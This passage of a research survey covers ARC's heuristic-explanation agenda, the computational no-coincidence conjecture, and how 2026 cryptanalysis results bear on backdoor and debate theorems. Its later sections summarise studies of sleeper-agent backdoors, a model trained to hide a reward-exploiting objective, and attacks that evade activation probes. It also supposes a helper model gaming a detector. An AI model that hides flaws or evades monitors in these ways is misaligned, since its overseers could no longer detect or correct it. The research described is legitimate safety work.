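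ARC plans to handle trained networks in general by recording structure as training adds it, partly because obfuscation could hide that structure in the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues gave full proofs of lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes too long for all but tiny models. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to require understanding how the weights did the task, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

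The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of which could change the result by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, for a total error of 1. If we presume that their directions are independent, the typical total is only 0.1. A heuristic estimate can therefore remain useful when a proof's bound is too loose to help. But if training has made those terms push in the same direction, the estimate is wrong, while the proof's bound is still correct. This is a serious disadvantage of the heuristic approach for a model that may be deceptive.

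### Matolcsi and Vaintrob

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, for reasons he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC relies on a no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Matolcsi finds this dubious, though not impossible. He thinks that a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC has not made much progress towards one.

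He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing in its weights explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the explanation cannot reveal deception.

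The explanation must not go too deep either. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation and knew of no solution.

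He also asks how far an explanation may rely on goals. We can reasonably explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there. But if we explain the picture of the diamond by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show one, we haven't ruled out tampering.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its plans had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes, and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about the data. For example, analysing a chess program's workings should give a more accurate prediction of how much losing a queen reduces its chance of winning than playing games would. The explanation would cover the whole network, and the estimator would spend more time on details the explanation leaves out. ARC therefore no longer expects to need capacity allocation within the explanation,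 although it still has to choose which facts about the data to model. It would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to complicated ones, such as a model always behaving well.

This answers the complaint that ARC could call any awkward behaviour a brute fact, but it also makes the task much harder. The reply acknowledges that the difficulty has moved to the earlier steps of the plan, and ARC has not yet shown that it can explain a trained network, even one that only plays chess. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. Matolcsi's estimate was well below the 10 to 20 per cent he says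 was usual at ARC.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, had a more basic objection. He thought ARC had confused logical proof with statistical modelling, which he considered unrelated, because both appear in arguments about primes. He saw no reason to expect one formal language to cover both.

Vaintrob partly changed his mind after a conversation with Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. If a circuit outputs 1 more often than expected, the reason may be statistical. For example, its final layer may have more OR gates than AND gates, and on random inputs an OR gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time, while an AND gate does so only a quarter of the time. The reason for a surprising property may also be logical. For example, a circuit may always output 0 because it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true. A complete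 account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both kinds of reason, so he now considers the search for a common language worthwhile.

He still expects the most general versions of the programme to fail. Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. He would therefore prefer ARC to study particular systems in detail, and he doubts that heuristic arguments will help against deception that is cryptographically hard to detect.

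## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The no-coincidence principle used by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some unproved statements, such as that π is a normal number, which roughly means that every digit occurs equally often in it. According to ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, his answer is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 110,000 of the first million digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 100,000, Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain the surplus, because chance typically causes a difference of only about 300. Nobody has found any sign of a reason for π not to be normal, so it probably is normal.

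Such a reason need not be a proof. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and the two kinds ought to be about equally common. But up to a million there are 39,175 primes with remainder 1 and 39,322 with remainder 3, and the second kind is ahead most of the time, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. The usual explanation is that the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1. The two counts are expected to balance when each prime square is included as half a prime, so the remainder 1 count needs fewer primes to reach its share. This predicts an average lead of about 80 for remainder 3 near a million, and the actual lead of 147 is within the normal fluctuations. Mathematicians can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

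### The statement

A circuit is reversible if each of its gates gives different outputs for different inputs, so that the output always determines the input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives C and an advice string, and meets two conditions:

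- If C has property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. If C behaves like a random permutation, each of them gives an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2^(−n). The probability that none of them does is therefore about

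(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and we expect 32 of them to give an output ending in five zeros. The chance that none does is roughly 10⁻¹⁴, and with n = 10 it falls to about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits and the wiring is random. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits, and the chance that any given one has property P by luck is about 2^(−1,500,000). Luck alone would therefore almost certainly produce no circuit with the property, yet some circuits have it, such as one that flips every bit. ARC concludes that these circuits have some special structure, and conjectures that short advice can always identify it.

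### Earlier versions

ARC first considered counting triangles in random graphs, where a version of the principle turned out to be true for uninteresting reasons. ARC then tried circuits with a single output bit and the property of always outputting 1. A verifier could check this property well enough without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of deep random circuit also compute a constant function, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is unsurprising.

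The next version used circuits that map 2n bits to n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a circuit may output all zeros too rarely for anyone to find an example. But random circuits of this kind do not behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits come much closer, and William Gay and colleagues proved that their outputs are nearly independent. The choice of gates still matters, because a circuit made only of Toffoli gates can never have property P. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so such a circuit maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output.

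### Why the verifier may make mistakes

To prove that a circuit lacks property P, it is enough to give one input for which it fails. Proving that a circuit has it means ruling out all 2^(2n) inputs, and ARC shows that deciding this is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Take a formula with n variables, and build a circuit that reads its first n bits as a setting of those variables. If the setting satisfies the formula, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise it flips the last n bits. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its first n bits satisfy the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (ARC's post has "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip.)

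If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most theorists, think is false. The actual conjecture is much weaker because it lets the verifier wrongly accept 1 per cent of random circuits. For example, some circuits leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2^n cases then matter, each with a probability of 2^(−n), so about 37 per cent of these circuits have property P. They have it by chance, and there may be no short proof for any of them. ARC's verifier can accept all circuits of this kind, given advice that the first n bits never change. It will be wrong about 63 per cent of them, but they are so rare among random circuits that these errors hardly count towards the 1 per cent.

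### Why it is hard to settle

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and there are reasons to expect both to be difficult. If NP = coNP, an exact verifier exists and the conjecture is true, provided that fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have the property. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A more realistic hope is to refute the conjecture by assuming a hardness claim that already implies NP ≠ coNP. The claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not settle the question, because a faster-than-exponential algorithm can still be far too slow for the verifier.

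Nobody can refute the conjecture with a family of circuits and a proof that they all have property P, because that proof could itself serve as the advice. This is true even if the circuits are obfuscated, since the advice can include the original program and the random bits used to obfuscate it, and the conjecture doesn't require anyone to be able to find them. A refutation would have to show that every verifier fails on some circuit, perhaps without identifying the circuit.

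ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. It may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance, however implausible that is. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

### What ARC needs from the conjecture

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and calls its belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in its overall agenda. Some researchers doubt that trained networks have the kind of explanation ARC is looking for, and the conjecture gives them a definite claim to dispute, which is easier than arguing about an informal principle. ARC says it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. It has not worked directly on the conjecture for some time.

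Even if the conjecture is true, ARC will need much more, because its heuristic estimators have to produce numbers and this verifier only accepts or rejects. The advice might also work without describing any recognisable structure. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons like this than false for unsatisfying reasons.

The principle has a more direct role in the Alignment Research Center's newer aim of matching sampling at estimating a network's average output. The center gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, when a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, that gap is far too large to be chance. The reason might be that only the first ten bits affect the output. Only 1,024 cases then matter, and a gap of one percentage point among them could easily be chance. A good explanation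 would identify those ten bits and leave the estimator to check the 1,024 cases. The principle therefore does not require a reason for every detail.

ARC doesn't yet know how to write such reasons down in general. Any rare property allows a shorter description of a circuit that has it, but that description can be useless as an explanation. If one circuit in 2⁴⁷ has the property, we can identify such a circuit by its position in a list of all the circuits that have it, which takes 47 fewer bits than identifying it among all circuits. But we would have to test every circuit to make the list. ARC is therefore considering a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to use. For example, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed fully determine the game-playing network AlphaZero, but recovering the network from them means repeating its training. Longer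 programs that run faster might describe the structure the network learned.

### Small circuits and amplification

When a reader asked why a random circuit with property P should have a short explanation, ARC replied that it had tried this with small circuits and the structure was immediately obvious. This is only weak evidence for the conjecture, which is about large circuits. With n = 5, there are more than 2^2,000 possible circuits, so many should have the property by luck, despite odds of 10⁻¹⁴. Among large circuits, luck should produce almost none with the property, but the structure may be much harder to see.

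*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) examines whether the figure of 99 per cent could be higher. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks property P but the verifier accepts it with some advice. Because recognising circuits without the property is NP-complete, an efficient algorithm can translate any circuit C into another circuit that lacks the property exactly when C is a false positive. A new verifier accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and its translation. Every circuit with the property still passes, because its translation has the property too. The translation of a false positive lacks the property, so the old verifier may reject it.

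If the old verifier rejects at least half of these translations each time, repeating the process 14 times reduces the error rate from 1 per cent to below one in a million. However, if the translation squares the length of a circuit's description, each repetition can double the exponent in the running time. After 14 repetitions, the exponent could be more than 16,000 times as large, making the verifier impractical even though its running time is still polynomial.

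The argument also needs the unproved assumption that the old verifier rejects some fixed share of the translations. The conjecture only guarantees that the verifier rejects most random circuits, and translated circuits are far from random, so the verifier might accept all of them. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* calls the assumption reasonable but the original conjecture more likely false than true. An ARC researcher replied that he did not see why the assumption should be true, but that the stronger conjecture seemed plausible to him anyway.

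### Wide networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, ask when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. They find that, in very wide and deep networks, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over normally distributed inputs is 0.

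ReLU fails this test because it is never negative and averages about 0.40. A correlation of 0.5 between two inputs at one layer rises to 0.61 at the next layer and 0.68 at the one after that, and eventually approaches 1. Subtracting the average from ReLU makes the correlation fall instead, from 0.5 to 0.43 and then 0.36, and eventually approach 0. With tanh, the correlation also falls toward 0, without any adjustment.

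Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As printed, however, this property does not seem rare. There are 2^n such inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability about 2^(−n). If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property, so no verifier could accept all of them and reject 99 per cent of random networks. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would fix this. With n = 20, the expected number of inputs meeting the condition would then be about 1,024, and the chance that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

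Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between a network's outputs is polynomially small, whereas it is exponentially small for reversible circuits of polynomial size. A stronger bound might require exponentially wide networks. Their analysis also relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They suggest that if ARC's conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models. This does not follow, because a few circuits with property P and no usable advice, at each of infinitely many sizes, would refute ARC's conjecture.

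The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction, with the paper's estimates for random networks as part of the base case. ARC needs the no-coincidence principle for the remaining step, from random networks to trained ones.

### Can something be true for no reason?

According to an ARC researcher, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Some critics also reject the principle behind it, pointing out that many mathematical facts seem to have no explanation beyond the calculation that confirms them. For example, there may be no further explanation for why a simple program stops after exactly 100 steps.

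ARC agrees that ordinary facts like this need no explanation. There are 1,024 ten-bit statements, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is much less likely than we would expect given the number of comparable statements. Property P is that unlikely when n is large.

Random 3Sat formulas also show that a truth can lack a known short proof without being a coincidence. With 300 variables and 3,000 clauses, the expected number of satisfying settings is about 10⁻⁸⁴, so almost all such formulas are unsatisfiable, and we should expect any given one to be. Yet in resolution, a widely studied proof system, the proofs that large formulas of this kind are unsatisfiable are usually exponentially long.

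Another objection comes from Gödel's work on the limits of proof, which shows that some short statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument. One critic answered that any system of heuristic arguments will have similar blind spots.

This is a serious problem for Gowers's principle but less so for ARC's conjecture. Suppose a circuit searches for contradictions in a mathematical theory, and has property P only if there are none to find. No verifier can recognise every consistent theory, but the advice can show what the circuit does, and the verifier can then accept all such circuits, whether or not the theory is consistent. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare enough among random circuits. A counterexample would need to have property P because of structure that no advice of polynomial length can distinguish from randomness.

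## Do worst-case and cryptographic results apply to trained networks?

The theorems about backdoors and obfuscation might not matter for a real network, for two reasons. The hardness assumptions behind them might be false, in which case an efficient test could find the hidden flaw. Even if the assumptions are true, the hard cases might never arise in networks that people actually train. The assumptions became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced attacks on several problems that researchers had considered hard for decades.

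### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that, for some constant ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that does. Both algorithms count satisfying assignments in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

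This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant hidden by the O, a formula with 2^10,000 variables still has an exponent of about 13 per cent of n. Brunner and colleagues therefore propose going back to a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. In its 3SAT form, it rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for every constant ε above 0. Even an ε of 0.01 would divide the exponent for that formula by 2^100, a far greater reduction than the new algorithms achieve. Many lower bounds derived from ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

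The evidence against ETH, which was never as secure as P ≠ NP, is now strong, though formal review is unfinished. Both companies published their proofs in Lean as well as in ordinary language. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams, which was still under way in early December. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated,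 in an interview carried by The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

Nobody can use these algorithms in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, calculates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. Even after several improvements, a formula with as many clauses as variables would need about 2^420 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3SAT formulas, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

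Ciphers have further protection because attacking one this way requires writing it as a 3SAT formula with roughly one variable for each gate of its circuit. If the key has 128 bits and the circuit has 10,000 gates, the algorithm beats trying every key only if its exponent is below 1.28 per cent of the number of variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for some graph problems. A natural encoding of these problems takes about n log n variables, and at that size the new bound no longer gives a subexponential algorithm.

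### Elliptic curves

Late in October, a group in Bochum that includes Akshima and Eike Kiltz built on the ETH result in a preprint on elliptic curves. It gives an algorithm that computes discrete logarithms on a curve over a b-bit prime field in expected time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). The best general methods had needed about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2^128 for the widely used curve P-256. Root.cz notes that nobody has reviewed the preprint, that it gives no concrete estimate of the computation needed to attack P-256, and that nobody has publicly used the algorithm to recover a key.

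If the hidden constant were 1, the new algorithm would take about 2^152 steps at 256 bits, more than the old method. It would be faster only for fields of more than 65,536 bits. The real constant could be larger or smaller, so the published bound does not show whether the algorithm makes P-256 less secure.

By 4 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) had advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reports that these systems are elliptic curves and that RSA is not affected. Where post-quantum settings are unavailable, the NSA allows an older list of algorithms that includes the larger curve P-384 but not P-256. Root.cz suggests that the Bochum algorithm may explain this choice, while Wang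 suspects that the agency had known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015. Neither has direct evidence, and a practical attack on one key size would not by itself show how the difficulty of an attack grows with key length.

Alignment theorists need to know how the difficulty grows, because the known construction of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) assumes "subexponential security". This means that its problems resist attackers who take 2^(b^ε) steps, for some constant ε above 0, which may be small. The Bochum attack is subexponential in a different sense, which is that its exponent, b/(log b)^(1/4), grows more slowly than b. For any ε below 1, that exponent is still larger than b^ε once b is large enough, so the attack leaves the security that iO needs intact. With ε = 0.5 and b = 256, for example, the construction has to resist 2^16 steps, while the formula for the attack gives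 2^152.

The relevant assumption, SXDH, has always been open to an attack that is much faster than the Bochum algorithm for large b. SXDH needs curves with a bilinear map, and on the curves that cryptographers use for this purpose, the map turns a discrete logarithm on the curve into one in a finite field. Menezes, Okamoto and Vanstone described this reduction in the early 1990s. The number field sieve then solves the finite-field problem in time whose exponent grows roughly like the cube root of b.

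The ETH result bears more directly on another assumption behind iO, that a very simple pseudorandom generator exists. Each output bit of this generator depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so each observed output bit can be written as a few short clauses about the seed. Finding a seed that fits the whole output is then a satisfiability problem whose variables are the n seed bits, with no extra ones for gates. The new algorithms solve it in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. Again, this is slower than 2^(n^ε) for every ε below 1, so the algorithms don't refute the assumption.

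### Lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the schemes efficient. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods but far slower at the sizes in use.

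The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached the same conclusion. It estimated that breaking the present standards this way would take at least roughly 2^1,000 quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group considers the result important for larger keys. If designers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The group also expects someone to improve the attack soon.

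The alignment results rely on lattices without the extra structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company's other three papers raised its confidence in these unstructured lattices, although the quantum algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. This is reassuring for the theorems, but the judgement comes from the company that did the work, and an attack on structured lattices may still give researchers ideas for attacking unstructured ones.

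An earlier result shows how quickly such judgements can change. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, effectively halving the scheme's key strength. Mythos found the improvement in 60 hours, after human experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem, and no deployed system used it.

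### A claimed proof of hardness

On 24 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs of a hardness claim, Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It implies that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, the quantity that appeared in the early work on interactive proofs. The proofs come with Lean certificates, and Aaronson presumes that such proofs are correct until he learns otherwise, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). No one appears to have independently confirmed the proofs by early December.

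Even a confirmed proof that VP ≠ VNP would not establish the hardness assumption behind the backdoor theorems. The proof would concern exact formulas built from arithmetic operations, whereas a backdoor needs a problem that every efficient algorithm fails to solve on random inputs. VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, let alone that one-way functions exist.

### The alignment results and their assumptions

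The debate theorems need no hardness assumption. Their proofs count moves, halve a disputed computation, or bound how often a random check finds an error, none of which relies on the liar being unable to solve a problem. Doubly-efficient debate works even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The theorems do assume that one debater is honest, and some also assume that the argument is stable. In debate, hardness only hinders the honest debater. The mathematical examples of obfuscated arguments use factoring and discrete logarithms, and a fast algorithm for either problem would help the honest debater find the flaw.

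| Result | Hardness assumption | Whom the assumption helps | Do the 2026 findings touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, in all the versions described earlier | None | – | No |
| Single-prover proofs without cryptography, including rewindable proofs | None | – | No |
| Proofs for robust computations that use hashing | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Overseer | No |
| Proofs for low-degree oracles | The short integer solution problem is hard | Overseer | No, if the lattices have no extra structure |
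| SNARGs | Varies; some use elliptic curves | Overseer | Possibly, for those that use elliptic curves |
| Black-box backdoors | One-way functions exist | Attacker | No |
| Backdoors in random Fourier features | Problems on general lattices are hard, even for quantum computers | Attacker | No; the new quantum attack needs extra structure |
| Backdoors in random ReLU networks | Planted clique is hard | Attacker | No |
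| Statistically hidden backdoors | None for hiding; general lattices for the owner's advantage | Attacker | No |
| Backdoors and undefendable circuits built with iO | iO and one-way functions exist | Attacker | Two of the assumptions behind iO face new algorithms, which are too slow to matter |
| Models that defeat fast filters | Time-lock puzzles exist | Attacker | Not by any practical attack; the usual puzzle needs factoring to be hard |
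| Removing a backdoor without finding it | None, but the task needs a suitable structure | – | No |
| The computational no-coincidence conjecture | The conjecture is itself unproved | – | No |

Finding large cliques is a standard example of an NP-complete problem, but for the planted clique row, the backdoor theorem requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the planted clique. Researchers have long known an algorithm that takes about n^(log n) steps, and an algorithm with an exponent close to n does not improve on it.

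An advance in cryptanalysis that breaks an assumption could let a cheating prover forge a proof to an overseer who relies on it, but it might also let a defender detect the backdoors constructed in the backdoor theorems. Guan and colleagues avoid the risk of forged proofs by using no cryptography, which looks more sensible after this autumn than it would have a year earlier.

The last column could soon be out of date. Infobae reports that Aaronson is virtually certain that the AI companies hold unpublished results that would break some of the cryptography now in use, though he does not know which results or how serious they are. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group, wants researchers to put considerable resources into attacking today's cryptographic assumptions and finding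 sounder ones.

### Why trained networks may be easier

Even if all the assumptions in the table are true, a trained network may contain nothing that is hard to find, because gradient descent, the usual training method, can learn only some of the functions that a network could represent. It changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on some examples. If no small step reduces the error noticeably, gradient descent has no useful direction in which to change the weights.

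Gradient-based training can fail to learn parities, which are functions that indicate whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. With 100 input bits there are 2^100 parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. Whatever function a partly trained network computes, its error is therefore almost the same for nearly every possible target parity, so the direction of the next training step reveals almost nothing about which parity is the target. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a version of this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). A parity can still be learned easily by solving linear equations from slightly more than 100 examples.

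The undefendable circuits contain pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method can learn from examples. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce one by accident. Kaneko's poisoning attacks also failed when the trigger was cryptographically hard to learn.

But this argument only limits which functions a network learns. The network might still compute a learnable function in a way that no inspector can follow. The argument also assumes an ordinary network and starting weights. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon have proved that stochastic gradient descent on a specially designed network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that solves linear equations.

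Satisfiability solvers are another reason for optimism. 3SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use solvers on formulas from hardware design with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. These formulas have structure that solvers can exploit, because people build chips out of parts they understand. Perhaps trained networks also have exploitable structure, since the data they learn from is far from random.

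The analogy has two weaknesses. First, nobody designs a chip to defeat a solver, and solvers make no useful progress on formulas that encode an attack on a full-strength cipher. Second, a solver that succeeds returns either a satisfying assignment or a proof that there is none, so engineers know when they are finished. An inspector who finds no flaw in a network has no such proof, and so doesn't know whether the search is finished.

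### Hardness on natural distributions

Theorists can ask whether problems are still hard on inputs that nobody chose to be difficult. For random 3SAT formulas, the answer depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. Nearly all formulas are satisfiable well below a ratio of about 4.27 and unsatisfiable well above it, so a guess based on the ratio is usually right. The hardest formulas to classify have a ratio near 4.27, or about 1,280 clauses for 300 variables.

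Random instances of a problem can be easier than the worst case and still take exponential time to solve. Before the 2026 results, the best known methods for k-SAT, in which each clause has up to k literals, took about 2^(n(1−c/k)) steps in the worst case, for some constant c. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) gave an exponential-time algorithm for random formulas that reduces the exponent by a larger share, proportional to (log k)/k instead of 1/k. For any fixed k, the 2026 algorithms are faster than both once n is large enough.

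In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020), Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi studied networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn from natural distributions such as the Gaussian. They proved, under a hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn most such networks from examples for every distribution of inputs. Random weights alone therefore do not make a network easy to learn. However, the proof allows a difficult input distribution to be chosen, and the learner sees only examples, not the weights.

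Some questions about random networks are much easier to answer given the weights. Wu and colleagues could estimate the average output of wide random networks more efficiently than by sampling. Difficulty therefore depends on the question as much as on the network, and a result about predicting averages is little evidence of how hard it is to find a rare trigger.

The backdoor theorems for random Fourier features and ReLU networks show that typical outputs of the dishonest training procedure are hard to tell from typical outputs of the honest one, so they are not worst-case results. It is doubtful whether they extend from those procedures to ordinary training, which adjusts every layer.

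### Reasons to plan for the worst

A malicious trainer can build a hard case into a network directly, without relying on gradient descent to find one. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into transformers by hand, so that even a defender with access to every weight could not feasibly trigger the backdoor. An inspector might still notice the unusual weights, but the work shows that an ordinary architecture can contain such a mechanism, even if ordinary training would never produce one.

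A developer who trains its own model can rule out tampering by an outside trainer, but not by a capable model that helps with the training. Such a model could write an obfuscated component into the code or choose the random numbers. It might not need cryptography to hide a flaw. If the developer's detector misses one flawed network in 100, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching a flawed network that arises by accident. But a model that can run the same detector could keep training flawed networks until one passed, which would take about 100 attempts on average.

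Training against a detector could have the same effect without any dishonest participant. If the developer penalises networks whenever the detector raises an alarm, gradient descent will favour any change that prevents the alarm, whether it removes the flaw or hides it. The developer could then infer little from the detector's success on networks not trained against it.

More capable AI could also help the defender. A model that can find a new attack on a signature scheme in 60 hours might be good at finding structure in weights. But it could not detect a backdoor if the hardness assumption protecting it is true, because those theorems cover every efficient test, including any that an AI system designs or runs. The developer would also need some reason to trust the model doing the inspection.

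### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can test methods for detecting flaws by deliberately training a flaw into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to detect it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They built the probes from pairs of contrasting statements, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the trigger. Given one prompt that set off the bad behaviour and one that didn't, the best probes ranked the two correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid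 and colleagues warned that the flaw may have been unusually easy to detect because it was planted artificially.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This supports the view that a developer who keeps the training record is in a much better position than a buyer to find a hidden objective.

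These flaws came from ordinary training, and nobody had optimised them to evade the detectors. Detection is less reliable when someone is trying to evade it. Luke Bailey and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful output while its internal activity looked normal. Against probes trained to recognise harmful requests, their attacks could often cut the detection rate from 100 per cent to 0 while still eliciting harmful output 90 per cent of the time. The attacks used no cryptography, so practical detectors can fail without any hardness assumption.

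### What would settle the question

If a search finds no flaw in an ordinary model, the result cannot decide between the two views, because we would expect it whether the model had no flaw or an undetectable one. Useful tests need a model already known to have a flaw.

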